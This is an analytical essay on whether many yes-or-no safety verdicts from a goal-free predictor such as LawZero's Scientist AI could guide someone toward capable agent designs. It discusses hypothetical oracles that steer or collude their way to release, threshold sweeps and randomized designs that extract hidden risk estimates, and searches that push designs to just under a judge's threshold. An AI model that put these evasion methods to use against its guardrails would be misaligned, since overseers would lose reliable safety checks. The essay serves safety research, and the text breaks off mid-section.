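# Repeated Yes-or-No Safety Verdicts as a Way to Search for AI Agent Designs

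## A predictor that says only whether an agent design is safe

An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal, such as running an experiment or repairing software, rather than only describing how to do it. People would like to know whether a powerful agent is safe before they build or release it. They might find out by asking a second AI system, which makes predictions and has no goals of its own. Its operators could restrict it to answering "pass" or "fail". One such answer reveals very little, but someone who asks hundreds of times and changes the design after each answer may learn a good deal about how to build an agent that passes, though it is not obvious how much.

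### The Scientist AI proposal

The Scientist AI is a detailed plan for a predictor of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a safer alternative to the general-purpose agents that the leading AI companies are trying to build. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is now developing the system.

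The 2025 plan has two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories that explain the available data, and weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. A theory that takes ten more binary digits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. An *inference machine* then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over all the weighted theories. For example, X might describe a drug and a group of patients, Y might be "the drug lowers mortality", and the output might be 0.3. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

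The averaging matters for safety questions. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that some action would kill people. A system that used a single theory might use the other one and treat the action as safe. The inference machine, if it works as planned, returns a probability of harm between the two theories' estimates.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three ingredients: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability. Its training aims to leave it without preferences by using a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for what happens after it answers. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this property consequence invariance in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview. They also describe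 the system slightly differently, as a *generator* that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an *estimator* that assigns the probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral, so the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly.

The plan also rules out memory between queries, because an agent needs somewhere to store its goals and its picture of its own situation. Each query goes to a fresh instance with nowhere to store these, and two identical queries get the same result. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a predictor as a *stateless* function, whose output depends only on the current query and which keeps no writable record of earlier ones. Past queries can affect an answer only if the operator chooses to include them in the text of the new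 query.

LawZero has not yet built the full system. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio said his team planned to train a rough first version soon. The 2026 paper includes a theorem that bounds, under stated assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor. The question about repeated verdicts is mostly about what could still go wrong even if the predictor is as honest and as free of goals as its designers hope.

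### From a probability to pass or fail

A *judge* is any system that answers pass or fail about a proposed agent. The simplest way to make one is to add a *risk threshold* to a predictor. In the 2025 proposal, the predictor estimates the probability that an output would violate at least one plausible reading of a safety rule, and the guardrail (a filter between an AI system and the world) rejects the output if that probability is above the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a design with an estimated risk of 0.9% passes, while designs with estimated risks of 1.1% and 80% both fail. The person who gets the answer cannot tell these two failures apart.

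The 2026 paper has a more careful rule, based only on the danger that releasing a prediction would add. The guardrail calculates the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, both for releasing the prediction and for withholding it. It blocks the release if the first value exceeds the second by at least a threshold α. If release would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69, so the guardrail would block the prediction if α were 0.5 and allow it if α were 1. For an agent design, the natural version would compare building the agent with not building it, though this assumes that not building it is the cautious choice.

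Pass-or-fail questions also fit the predictor's format. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2026 paper that "the probability of y given x is less than b" is a true-or-false statement once the data and the starting assumptions are fixed. This holds even when y concerns something nobody can observe directly, such as an agent's intentions. But an operator who wants to reveal only pass or fail has to fix b in advance. A searcher who could vary b could ask whether the risk is below 50%, then below 25% or 75% depending on the answer. Ten such answers would narrow the probability to a range about a thousandth wide.

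A fail can mean that the design is dangerous on any ordinary reading of the safety rule, that it is dangerous only on an unusual reading, or that the predictor is unsure. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a harm can be read in several ways, the system's probabilities move away from 0 and 1, and the request will probably be refused. A *false pass* is a pass verdict on an unsafe design, and even a predictor with accurate risk estimates will give some. If 1,000 designs each carry a well-estimated 0.5% risk and the threshold is 1%, all of them pass, and about five will turn out to be harmful.

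### Why anyone would submit agent designs

Most of the discussion of guardrails concerns single actions. For example, an agent proposes to run a command, and the predictor estimates whether the command would do harm. In two of the uses in the 2025 proposal, the predictor evaluates the agent itself.

The first is a check before deployment. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could evaluate an agent's *policy*, its strategy for turning observations into actions, during training. It could also generate stress tests, flag dangerous edge cases and suggest safer modifications.

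The other, more ambitious use is to help human researchers with two questions about superintelligent agents, meaning agents more capable than people: whether it is possible to design one that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. The paper argues that such an agent may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue one. It also argues for using a predictor in this research, because an untrusted agent that helped to design its successor might insert a back door that no human reviewer could find, whereas a predictor with no goals would have no motive to. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of its formal safety case, lists AI safety among the fields where the system could speed up research. It also states that the safety case covers neither deliberate misuse nor the safety of larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor.

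As described, neither use limits the predictor to pass-or-fail answers. A system that suggests modifications is already helping to design the agent, and a full answer to "if so, how?" would be close to a blueprint. A cautious operator might add the pass-or-fail restriction to get the safety check without the design advice. LawZero has considered a similar restriction for the general public. Fornasiere and colleagues think a public version might be safe if users could ask only factual questions and could not ask about the behavior of agents. For example, users could not ask what an expert chemist would do, in their position, to synthesize LSD. Whether an agent design would cause harm is also a question about the behavior of an agent, so under that rule only people with special access could ask it.

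### The search loop

A *design* is a full or partial specification of an agent. It can include the architecture, the training recipe, the trained weights, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to tools and to its own earlier outputs. The *searcher* is the person or program that proposes designs and reads the verdicts. In each round of the loop, the searcher submits a design, the judge returns pass or fail, and the searcher uses the answer to decide what to submit next.

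Suppose a searcher wants an agent to run a chemistry laboratory. The first design has internet access and remembers everything from one task to the next, and it fails. The searcher removes the internet access, but the second design fails too. For the third, the searcher restores the internet access and wipes the agent's memory after every task, and this design passes. The searcher can now reasonably guess that long-term memory caused the failures, and will probably leave it out of the next ten designs.

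The predictor in this story doesn't need to remember anything. It would have given the same three answers to three strangers on three different days. Only the searcher's notes connect the answers, so the search can carry information from one query to the next even though the predictor does not. Statelessness protects against a predictor that pursues its own plan across many queries, but not against a searcher who does so. Bengio and colleagues themselves warned in 2025 that a user who queries the predictor repeatedly and acts on the answers can turn it into an agent.

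Bengio described a similar loop to 80,000 Hours. If developers train an agent separately from its guardrail, and the agent's training data includes what the guardrail rejected in the past, the agent might find a loophole. He proposes training the two together, which only someone who controls both can do. The 2026 paper includes a related warning that many releases, each acceptable alone, could combine into a larger effect, so a threshold on single queries does not establish that a whole sequence is safe.

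A *verdict* is one pass-or-fail answer, such as the "fail" on the first laboratory agent. A *transcript* is the full sequence of verdicts a searcher has received, which in the example is fail, fail, pass. Querying is *adaptive* when the searcher chooses each question based on the answers so far, as when the searcher changed the agent's memory after the second failure. It is *non-adaptive* when the searcher settles every question beforehand, for instance by writing down twenty designs and then submitting them all.

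A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. If one answer is more likely than the other, the question yields less information on average. When a share p of designs pass and the searcher knows nothing else about the design being tested, a verdict gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This is 1 bit if half of all designs pass, but only about 0.08 if one in a hundred does, because the searcher could have guessed "fail" and been right 99% of the time. The *base rate* of a property is the share of designs that have it before anyone applies a test, so the base rate of passing in the second case is 1%.

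*Leakage* is the information, measured in bits, that a transcript reveals about the judge or about which designs work. If the transcript lets a searcher narrow sixteen equally likely training recipes to eight, it has leaked one bit about the recipes. Twenty verdicts can form 1,048,576 different transcripts, so they leak at most 20 bits. A transcript can leak one kind of information without the other. A searcher might learn a lot about what the judge rejects but nothing about how to make an agent competent, because a program that does nothing would also pass.

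A *held-out test* is a test whose results the searcher never sees during the search. It is one way to find out whether the search has produced something sound or only something that suits the judge. For example, a different team could run a second safety examination once, on the final design, after the searcher has stopped.

### Two meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the AI safety literature, it means an AI that people confine to answering questions, and writers often use it for systems like the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues place their design in that tradition, and the worries they take from it are about the oracle itself, that it might have goals or might choose its answers to influence the people who read them. Even an honest forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election shifts votes.

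In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers one kind of query in a single step. It has no goals. Researchers study what an algorithm can accomplish by calling it. For example, if an oracle reports whether a guess is above a secret whole number from 1 to 1,024, a program can find the number in ten calls by halving the range each time.

A pass-or-fail judge is an oracle in both the AI safety sense, a system that only answers questions, and the computer science sense, a black box that an algorithm can query. Evidence that the judge is free of hidden goals and manipulation does not show how much a determined caller could compute using its answers.

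### The disagreement

The dispute is over whether a long series of verdicts, with each question chosen based on earlier answers, would substantially help a searcher build a capable agent, and whether it would also favor designs that only look safe to the judge. People can disagree about this even if they agree that the judge is honest, has no goals and reveals only pass or fail.

One view is that yes-or-no answers reveal too little to matter. Another is that the answers together guide the search, so the predictor helps design the agent even though it never makes a suggestion. A third is that the answers do influence which design is chosen, but that discarding failed designs is much milder than optimizing against the test.

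## The case that yes-or-no answers reveal too little to matter

A pass-or-fail judge could use its answers to steer people. Even if the judge is honest, a searcher could extract too much information from its answers. The case for not worrying is that a one-bit answer gives little opportunity for either. The argument about steering came first, in work on oracles that might be hostile.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

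In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the question-answering system, or oracle, is arbitrarily intelligent, maximizes a reward, and would get the most reward by escaping the computer that confines it. They also assume that at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release, perhaps by tricking or bribing whoever reads it. If such an oracle can output anything, it will output a message that frees it.

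Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that its operators know or strongly expect to be safe. In the extreme case, the operators ask a single question and the list contains only "yes" and "no". The oracle still has the same motive to escape, but neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only answers shorter than that.

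A restriction like this also deals with one complaint about the Scientist AI. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that a system without goals might answer "How can cancer be cured?" with a list of steps, one of which could be to build an agent. A judge that can output only pass or fail cannot produce such a list, so somebody else has to write the plan before the judge can assess it.

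Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle's reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the oracle optimizes only for the reward for its next answer and not for the state of the world many questions later. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its release.

The same problem can arise with several oracles. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is fine if they can check the first half of the answer, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would collect the reward for escaping. The operators' confidence in the 32 short messages, even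 if justified, is little evidence that all 1,024 combinations are safe.

Collusion requires motives, and LawZero's predictor is supposed to have none. It also has nowhere to store a plan between queries. But two honest 5-bit answers still combine into a 10-bit answer, which is why the operators wanted both. Similarly, a searcher could use ten honest verdicts to choose which of 1,024 designs to build.

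### Coordinated false passes

LawZero's 2026 paper gives a reason to expect that its predictor would not try to steer anyone. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the risk either consistently across many queries or by an enormous amount.

Their example is a mental-health chatbot with the predictor as its guardrail. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, so the guardrail would have to approve 10,000 replies it should have blocked. Suppose one predictor in a hundred makes any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent. Then the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

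The authors offer this number only to give a sense of scale. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that misjudges one kind of manipulative reply will probably misjudge others like it. Their theorem does not need independence. It sorts the predictors that training might produce into *loss bands*, groups whose predictions are about equally far from the ideal ones overall. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

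P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The bound holds because the probability is at most C × R within each band, so the average over all the bands is at most C × R too.

The hard part is arguing that R and C are both small. The argument that R is small is geometric. A predictor answers a vast number of possible queries, and only a few of them matter for a given harm. Suppose 10,000 queries matter out of a trillion. If a predictor's errors point in a random direction in the space of all queries, then on average only one hundred-millionth of their total squared size falls on the queries that matter. Predictors whose errors are concentrated on those queries are exponentially rare. The argument that C is small rests on consequence invariance, which means that the effects of a predictor's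 answers don't influence its training. Training therefore doesn't distinguish between two equally accurate predictors, even if one is dangerous, so it could favor the dangerous one only by accident.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The geometric argument could also fail if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

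The argument also fits chatbot replies better than agent designs, because one wrongly approved reply usually does little damage, while one false pass could be enough to release a dangerous agent. The theorem makes it less likely that a predictor would deliberately lead a searcher, verdict by verdict, toward a dangerous design. It gives much less protection against a single mistake about the final design, and it explicitly excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

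### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's safety case excludes deliberate misuse, agentic scaffolds, queries written to fool the predictor, groups of interacting predictors, and the question of whether the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard. The search loop falls under the first two exclusions, because a person who uses honest verdicts to build a dangerous agent is misusing the predictor, and a program that proposes designs and reads the verdicts is a scaffold.

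*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short critique of two earlier papers by Bengio and his collaborators, makes a similar objection. It argues that the case for a predictor without goals holds only for the "unharnessed predictor", before anyone connects it to other software. Whether people leave it unharnessed is a question of governance that no theorem about training can settle. The critique carries little authority, because the forum LessWrong rejected it automatically under a rule against text written with language models. It also does not discuss the 2026 theorem.

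LawZero concedes much of this, though. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a language model trained only to predict human text has no goals as a predictor, but "can easily be given goal-directedness through deployment scaffolding". *AI Safety* (2026) describes plans for an external scaffold that would receive a goal, make a plan and propose actions, such as installing a software patch, while the predictor estimates what would happen. It treats LawZero's approach as a safeguard for the model, and says developers would need to combine it with checks on the whole system.

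So the theorem supports the honesty of the verdicts, but it does not address how much a searcher could learn from honest ones. Defenders of pass-or-fail answers need a different argument to show that a searcher would learn little.

### Counting the transcripts

Suppose a searcher wants a design from some target set, such as agents that can run a chemistry laboratory without supervision. Let p be the searcher's best chance of naming such a design without verdicts. Now the searcher receives k verdicts, choosing each question based on the earlier answers, and then names a final design.

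There are at most 2ᵏ possible transcripts. Once the searcher has settled on a method, including the results of any coin flips it uses, each transcript leads to exactly one final design. The search can therefore end in at most 2ᵏ different designs, and in principle the searcher could list them all before asking the first question. Each design on the list has a chance of at most p of being in the target set, because the searcher could have named it without asking anything. The search can succeed only if at least one design on the list is in the target set, so

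P(success with k verdicts) ≤ 2ᵏ × p.

For example, if p is one in a trillion, ten verdicts raise the chance of success to at most about one in a billion. Adapting the questions to earlier verdicts cannot beat this limit, because the list already includes the outcome of every possible sequence of follow-up questions. The limit holds for any judge, even one that knows which designs are in the target set and chooses its verdicts to help.

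This argument may have a gap, because the searcher may lack computing power rather than information. An unlimited computer might work out a good design from published research alone, in which case p would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. A real searcher cannot do that, but the judge may have done an enormous calculation to reach each verdict, and perhaps a few verdicts could pass on the benefit.

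They could, but only to the same limited extent. The searcher could replace the judge with a coin and run the same method, treating heads as pass and tails as fail. The chance that all k flips match the verdicts the judge would have given is 1/2ᵏ, and when they match, the search ends in the same design. A searcher with no judge and essentially the same computing power therefore succeeds at least 1/2ᵏ times as often as a searcher with one. This gives the same bound as before, with p now being the best chance of success that someone with limited computing power has without the judge.

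The guessing argument also gives the saving in attempts. Anyone who could succeed with k verdicts could succeed without them by working through every possible transcript, which takes at most 2ᵏ attempts. Ten verdicts therefore save at most a factor of 1,024, and thirty save at most a factor of about a billion. (Without the judge, the searcher needs some other way to recognize success, such as building each design and trying it out.)

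Restricting the predictor to pass-or-fail answers greatly reduces the number of possible transcripts. If it gave risk estimates rounded to the nearest percent, each answer could take 101 values, and ten answers could form about 10²⁰ transcripts instead of 1,024.

The limit also applies to a searcher who would settle for partial success. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) discusses the "miracle" theorem, which covers any *gain function*, a rule that scores each guess by how useful it is. For example, a design might earn half a point if it has the right architecture but the wrong training recipe. The theorem implies that k verdicts can multiply the searcher's expected score by at most 2ᵏ.

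How reassuring this bound is depends heavily on p, the chance of naming a good design without any verdicts. If p is one in a trillion, thirty verdicts raise the chance of success to at most about one in a thousand, but at forty verdicts the bound exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. If p is one in ten thousand, that happens at the fourteenth verdict. Nobody knows p for a powerful agent, and it must vary greatly between searchers, since a company that already builds capable agents is much more likely than an amateur to name a good design. The bound is therefore strong when a searcher starts far from the target and gets only a handful of verdicts. It gives little reassurance about hundreds of verdicts, although a searcher may in practice learn much less from them than the bound allows.

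### Lopsided verdicts

A defender of the view can reply that most verdicts carry much less than one bit. If only 1% of the submitted designs fail, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, so 1,000 verdicts carry at most about 81 bits. A pass carries only about 0.014 bits because the searcher expected it, while the rare fail carries about 6.6 bits.

Password checks are an extreme case. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that checking one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "wrong".

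These averages can be misleading. Someone who checks one password and, if it is wrong, guesses another has two chances in 2⁶⁴ of finding the right one instead of one. The check doubles the probability of success, just as an evenly balanced question could. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* explains that average information is the right measure when people use a channel many times, but not when an attacker sees only a few outputs. For such an attacker, it uses a measure based on the chance of guessing the secret. A searcher who needs only one good design is in a similar position, so 81 bits is not a strict limit on what 1,000 verdicts could do.

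Counting the possible transcripts gives a strict limit on how much the verdicts can reveal. Suppose a searcher receives 1,000 verdicts and at most three are fails, perhaps because the operator would end the search at the third. There is one possible transcript with no fails, 1,000 with one, 499,500 with two and 166,167,000 with three, for a total of 166,667,501, or about 27.3 bits. The 1,000 verdicts can therefore multiply the searcher's chance of success by at most about 167 million, which is less than 28 unrestricted verdicts could. With a limit of ten fails, the transcripts could carry about 78 bits.

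Without a limit on fails, the searcher has a lot of influence over how evenly verdicts split between pass and fail. Even if ordinary designs rarely fail, a searcher who can work out the judge's approximate threshold can then submit borderline designs that are about equally likely to pass or fail, so each verdict will provide close to a full bit of information.

### Bits of information and bits of optimization

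Twenty-seven bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text, but a small amount of information can have very large effects. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the assumption that so little information could not make much difference to anyone.

We can compare information with its effects by measuring both in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, defines the optimization behind an outcome by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good. If the share is s, the optimization is log₂(1/s) bits. An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities represents 10 bits, and one in the best millionth represents about 20. A natural guess is that each bit of information a searcher receives can add at most one bit of optimization.

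Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove something similar for physical systems. They study a controller that tries to reduce a system's *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about the system's state, measured in bits. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, while a closed-loop controller looks first. Their theorem is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I,

where the two ΔH terms are the largest reductions in entropy that each kind of controller can achieve, and I is the information the closed-loop controller has gathered about the system. Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping the switch without looking leaves it just as uncertain as before. A controller that looks first gains one bit and can make sure that the switch ends up off, which removes one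 bit of entropy. If the controller could instead force the switch off whatever its position, it would not need to look at all.

Touchette and Lloyd note that reducing uncertainty is only part of getting what one wants. Control can also be measured by how many different results a person could choose to bring about, and by that measure the natural guess is wrong.

A hypothetical machine has a million switches in random positions. If its user enters the correct 50-bit password, it sets all of them as the user instructs. Otherwise, it leaves them alone. A user who doesn't know the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, and so has on average about a billionth of a bit of influence over the switches. Learning those 50 bits lets the user choose the position of every switch, which raises that influence to a million bits.

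This is consistent with the counting bound. Learning the password raises the chance of getting into the machine from 1/2⁵⁰ to 1, a factor of exactly 2⁵⁰. The bound limits the chance of hitting a target but not how much the searcher can do after hitting it. The control theorem also holds, but it is unhelpful here. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer treatment of the same theorem, the open-loop term is the best a controller could do from any starting distribution. That includes a case where the password is fixed in advance and the controller enters it without looking. The benchmark is therefore already about a million bits, and adding fifty bits hardly changes it.

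In a search for agent designs, the verdicts could work like a password. Suppose a developer has the chips, training data and published research to build a powerful agent, but does not know which of a billion combinations of settings will work. Thirty bits are enough to identify the right one. The finished agent might write software or run experiments for years, and the small amount of information used to find it would not limit how much it could do.

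Probably the best remaining defense of this view is that thirty bits would do almost nothing for someone without the chips and data, and a developer who has them was already close to finding the design. This is true, but the rest of the search can still be expensive. If testing each candidate takes a training run that costs $10 million, then by the guessing argument ten verdicts could replace as many as 1,023 extra runs, saving about $10 billion, provided the verdicts are informative about what the developer is trying to find.

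## The case that verdicts combine into a guided search

A verdict can at most halve the possibilities a searcher must consider, and a badly chosen question rules out far fewer. People who worry about repeated verdicts argue that a searcher can choose good questions, and that a few dozen answers to them are enough to guide a search. Much of their case comes from computer science and mathematics, where researchers have long studied how much a program can find out from a black box that answers only yes or no.

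### Recovering the risk estimate

A pass-or-fail judge hides the predictor's risk estimate, but a searcher who can vary the threshold can recover it by halving the range of possible values with each verdict. Finding the estimate to within e takes about log₂(1/e) verdicts, which is about 7 for one percentage point and 20 for one part in a million.

The Scientist AI is well suited to this kind of threshold sweep because its guardrails depend on accurate answers to such questions. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin based on how far the predictor's estimates may be from the ideal ones. A sweep can recover the predictor's estimate as precisely as the searcher likes, but precision finer than the estimate's possible error doesn't help the searcher measure the real risk.

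The operator can prevent a simple sweep by fixing the threshold, say at 1%, but the searcher may then be able to vary the design instead. For example, they could submit a program that runs the agent with probability q and otherwise does nothing. If the agent's risk is 8%, the program's risk is 8% times q, so it passes when q is below one in eight and fails above that. The searcher can find this cutoff by repeated halving and use it to calculate the agent's risk. An operator could refuse to judge designs that include this kind of random choice, but many ordinary settings would work nearly as well, such as how many hours the agent may run or how much money it may spend. A searcher could rank two agents by how many hours each can run and still pass.

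Even a system that answers ordinary questions gives a kind of verdict when it refuses. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm. A 30% risk is far too high, so the system returns "noprediction". The user sees neither number but can guess that the steps might work, because the system could probably have safely released a prediction that they would almost certainly fail.

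### Comparisons and hill climbing

Risk estimates for two designs show which is safer. A searcher can often make the same comparison with fewer verdicts by finding a single threshold that one design passes and the other fails. The searcher can then improve a design step by step, making a small change, keeping it if the new version is better, and repeating. Opticians do this when they swap lenses and ask "better or worse?"

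Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, turn this into an algorithm with a guarantee. In their setting, a design is a list of n numbers. The algorithm picks one number at random, holds the others fixed, and uses comparisons to narrow down its best value, roughly halving the range each time. It then repeats this with another number. The guarantee holds when the quantity to be minimized is *strongly convex*, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped and curves upward by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Such a graph has only one low point, so the search cannot get stuck at the wrong one.

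The most relevant finding compares methods that see numerical scores with methods that learn only which of two designs is better. If the scores contain random noise, the error remaining after T queries shrinks in proportion to 1/√T at best. Comparisons achieve the same rate, although the known guarantee for them worsens faster as n grows. Hiding the scores may therefore slow a search much less than one would expect.

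Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, show that a guided search needs only a consistent ranking with a suitably regular shape, not an underlying score. Their method uses comparisons to estimate the direction in which a design improves fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. With d settings, a starting point at distance D from the best design and a target gap of ε, it needs on the order of dD²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 settings and a target gap one-tenth of the starting distance, this comes to about 2,000 times some constant. Scheinberg and Xiong note that simpler methods, which try nearby points and move to any better one, can take exponentially long in the worst case if they can use only comparisons.

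### Twenty choices

The number of verdicts a search needs can vary widely. Suppose a design consists of 20 on-or-off choices, such as whether the agent has long-term memory and whether it can use the internet. The searcher wants one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations.

First, suppose the judge will judge partial designs and passes any that could be completed into the wanted one. The searcher submits a design with the first choice on and the other nineteen left open. A pass means the first choice should be on, and a fail means it should be off. Repeating this for each choice gives the searcher the whole design in 20 verdicts, the fewest the counting bound allows.

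Now suppose the judge evaluates only complete designs and passes only the right one. Every fail eliminates one combination, and all fails look alike, so the searcher can do no better than try the combinations one by one, which takes about 524,000 verdicts on average. *On the Rényi-Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (2021) studies an intermediate case, a guessing game in which each question can cover at most k of n possibilities, so the answerer can say "no" to about n/k questions in a row. If one question could cover 1,024 of the designs, the searcher would need at most about 1,024 questions to find the right batch and ten more to find the right design within it.

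A judge that evaluates only complete designs can still guide an easy search if the choices affect risk separately. Suppose each of 20 choices adds or removes some risk regardless of the others, and the searcher wants the safest combination. The searcher can find it in 20 comparisons, each between a design with one choice on and the same design with it off. This may not require varying the threshold, because the searcher can start from a design that barely passes and flip one choice at a time. If the new version fails, the flip raised the risk, and if it passes, the flip lowered the risk or raised it too little to change the verdict.

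Real choices probably interact. Internet access may be harmless for an agent with no memory and dangerous for one that can store a plan. Suppose the 20 choices fall into separate groups, and choices affect each other only within a group. A group of s choices has 2ˢ combinations, and finding the best of them takes 2ˢ − 1 comparisons. The total depends heavily on the size of the groups:

| Choices in each group | Comparisons needed |
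|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 124 |
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

Every row has about a million designs, and each answer is a single bit. The danger of a series of verdicts therefore depends mainly on how the choices interact and which questions the searcher may ask. Nobody knows which row best describes real agent designs, but engineers often improve AI systems by changing one or two settings at a time, which would rarely work if every setting interacted with every other.

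Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They write that reliably finding a needle in a haystack requires "a signal of proximity", and their training method gives no such signal for dangerous predictors. But once the predictor is trained, its verdicts may give such a signal to someone searching for an agent design.

### Maximizing capability among the designs that pass

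Hill climbing on risk alone has an obvious flaw, which is that the safest design is usually a program that does nothing. The main argument for the guided-search view gets around this by separating two measurements. The searcher measures capability without the judge, for instance by building each agent and counting how many laboratory tasks it completes. The judge only marks out which designs are permitted. The searcher then looks for the most capable design that passes:

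maximize c(x) over all designs x in S,

where c(x) is the measured capability of design x and S is the set of designs that pass.

The search doesn't need verdicts on capability, so an operator could forbid every question about how well an agent works without changing the search. It would also work if safety and capability were unrelated, because the searcher has a separate source of information about each.

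Mathematicians call a black box that reports only whether a point is inside a set a *membership oracle*. Yudin and Nemirovskii gave the first algorithm for optimizing with one, a version of the ellipsoid method, according to *The Complexity of the Consistency and N-representability Problems for Quantum States* (2007). Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver later showed how to reduce several such problems to one another, but their method of optimizing from membership answers appears to need at least n¹⁰ queries for n settings. Lee, Sidford and Vempala reduced this to about n², ignoring logarithmic factors, in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles* (2017). For 20 settings, n¹⁰ is about ten trillion and n² is 400.

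Their algorithm uses a failed design to rule out many others. It begins with a design known to pass. When another design fails, the algorithm searches along the line between the two, halving the distance each time, until it finds the boundary of the permitted set. It then shifts the starting point slightly in each of the n settings and finds the boundary again, which shows how the boundary tilts. From the tilt it can draw a plane with all the permitted designs on one side (or very nearly all, since the measurements are approximate) and discard everything on the other. Each cut takes about n queries, and about n cuts are enough to close in on the best design.

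This works only if the permitted set is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. A ball is convex, but a ring is not, because a line between opposite sides crosses the hole. The capability measure also has to be well behaved, with a single peak and no dips between good designs. (Formally, Lee and colleagues minimize a convex function, and here that function would be capability with its sign reversed.)

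Agent designs need not have either property. Some choices, such as which architecture to use, have no halfway option. Where a halfway design does exist, it may be worse than both ends. For example, an agent with full internet access might pass if a person approves each of its actions, and an agent that acts without approval might pass if it has no internet access. An agent that can reach half the internet and needs approval for half its actions might well fail. In a set like this, a cut based on one part of the boundary could remove the best designs elsewhere. The searcher can still look for improvements near designs that already pass, but has no guarantee of finding the best design, or of finding a good one quickly.

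If capability tends to rise with risk, the most capable permitted design will often be close to the risk threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the search will tend to produce agents with an estimated risk just under 1%, even if designs with a risk of 0.01% are available. Small errors by the judge matter most for the designs the search favors, because those designs are close to the threshold.

The verdicts change what gets built, although a defender of pass-or-fail answers could object, largely correctly, that the searcher in this story finds the capable designs without help and the judge contributes only safety, which is what people wanted from it. Suppose one design in a hundred passes, and each training run again costs $10 million. A developer who consults the judge first pays for one training run per hundred designs. A developer without a judge who wants a safe and capable agent might have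 to train all hundred, at a cost of $1 billion, and then find some other way to check them. A reckless developer saves nothing, because it would have built the most capable design anyway. The verdicts therefore give the biggest speedup to developers who intend to respect them, and whether that is good depends largely on how often a pass is wrong.

### Wrong verdicts

A real judge will make mistakes, but a few wrong answers may not throw the search off. Mathematicians have studied this problem in the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be lies. *On an enhancement of RNA probing data using Information Theory* (2019) traces the game to Rényi in 1961 and Ulam in 1976, and notes its connection to error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels.

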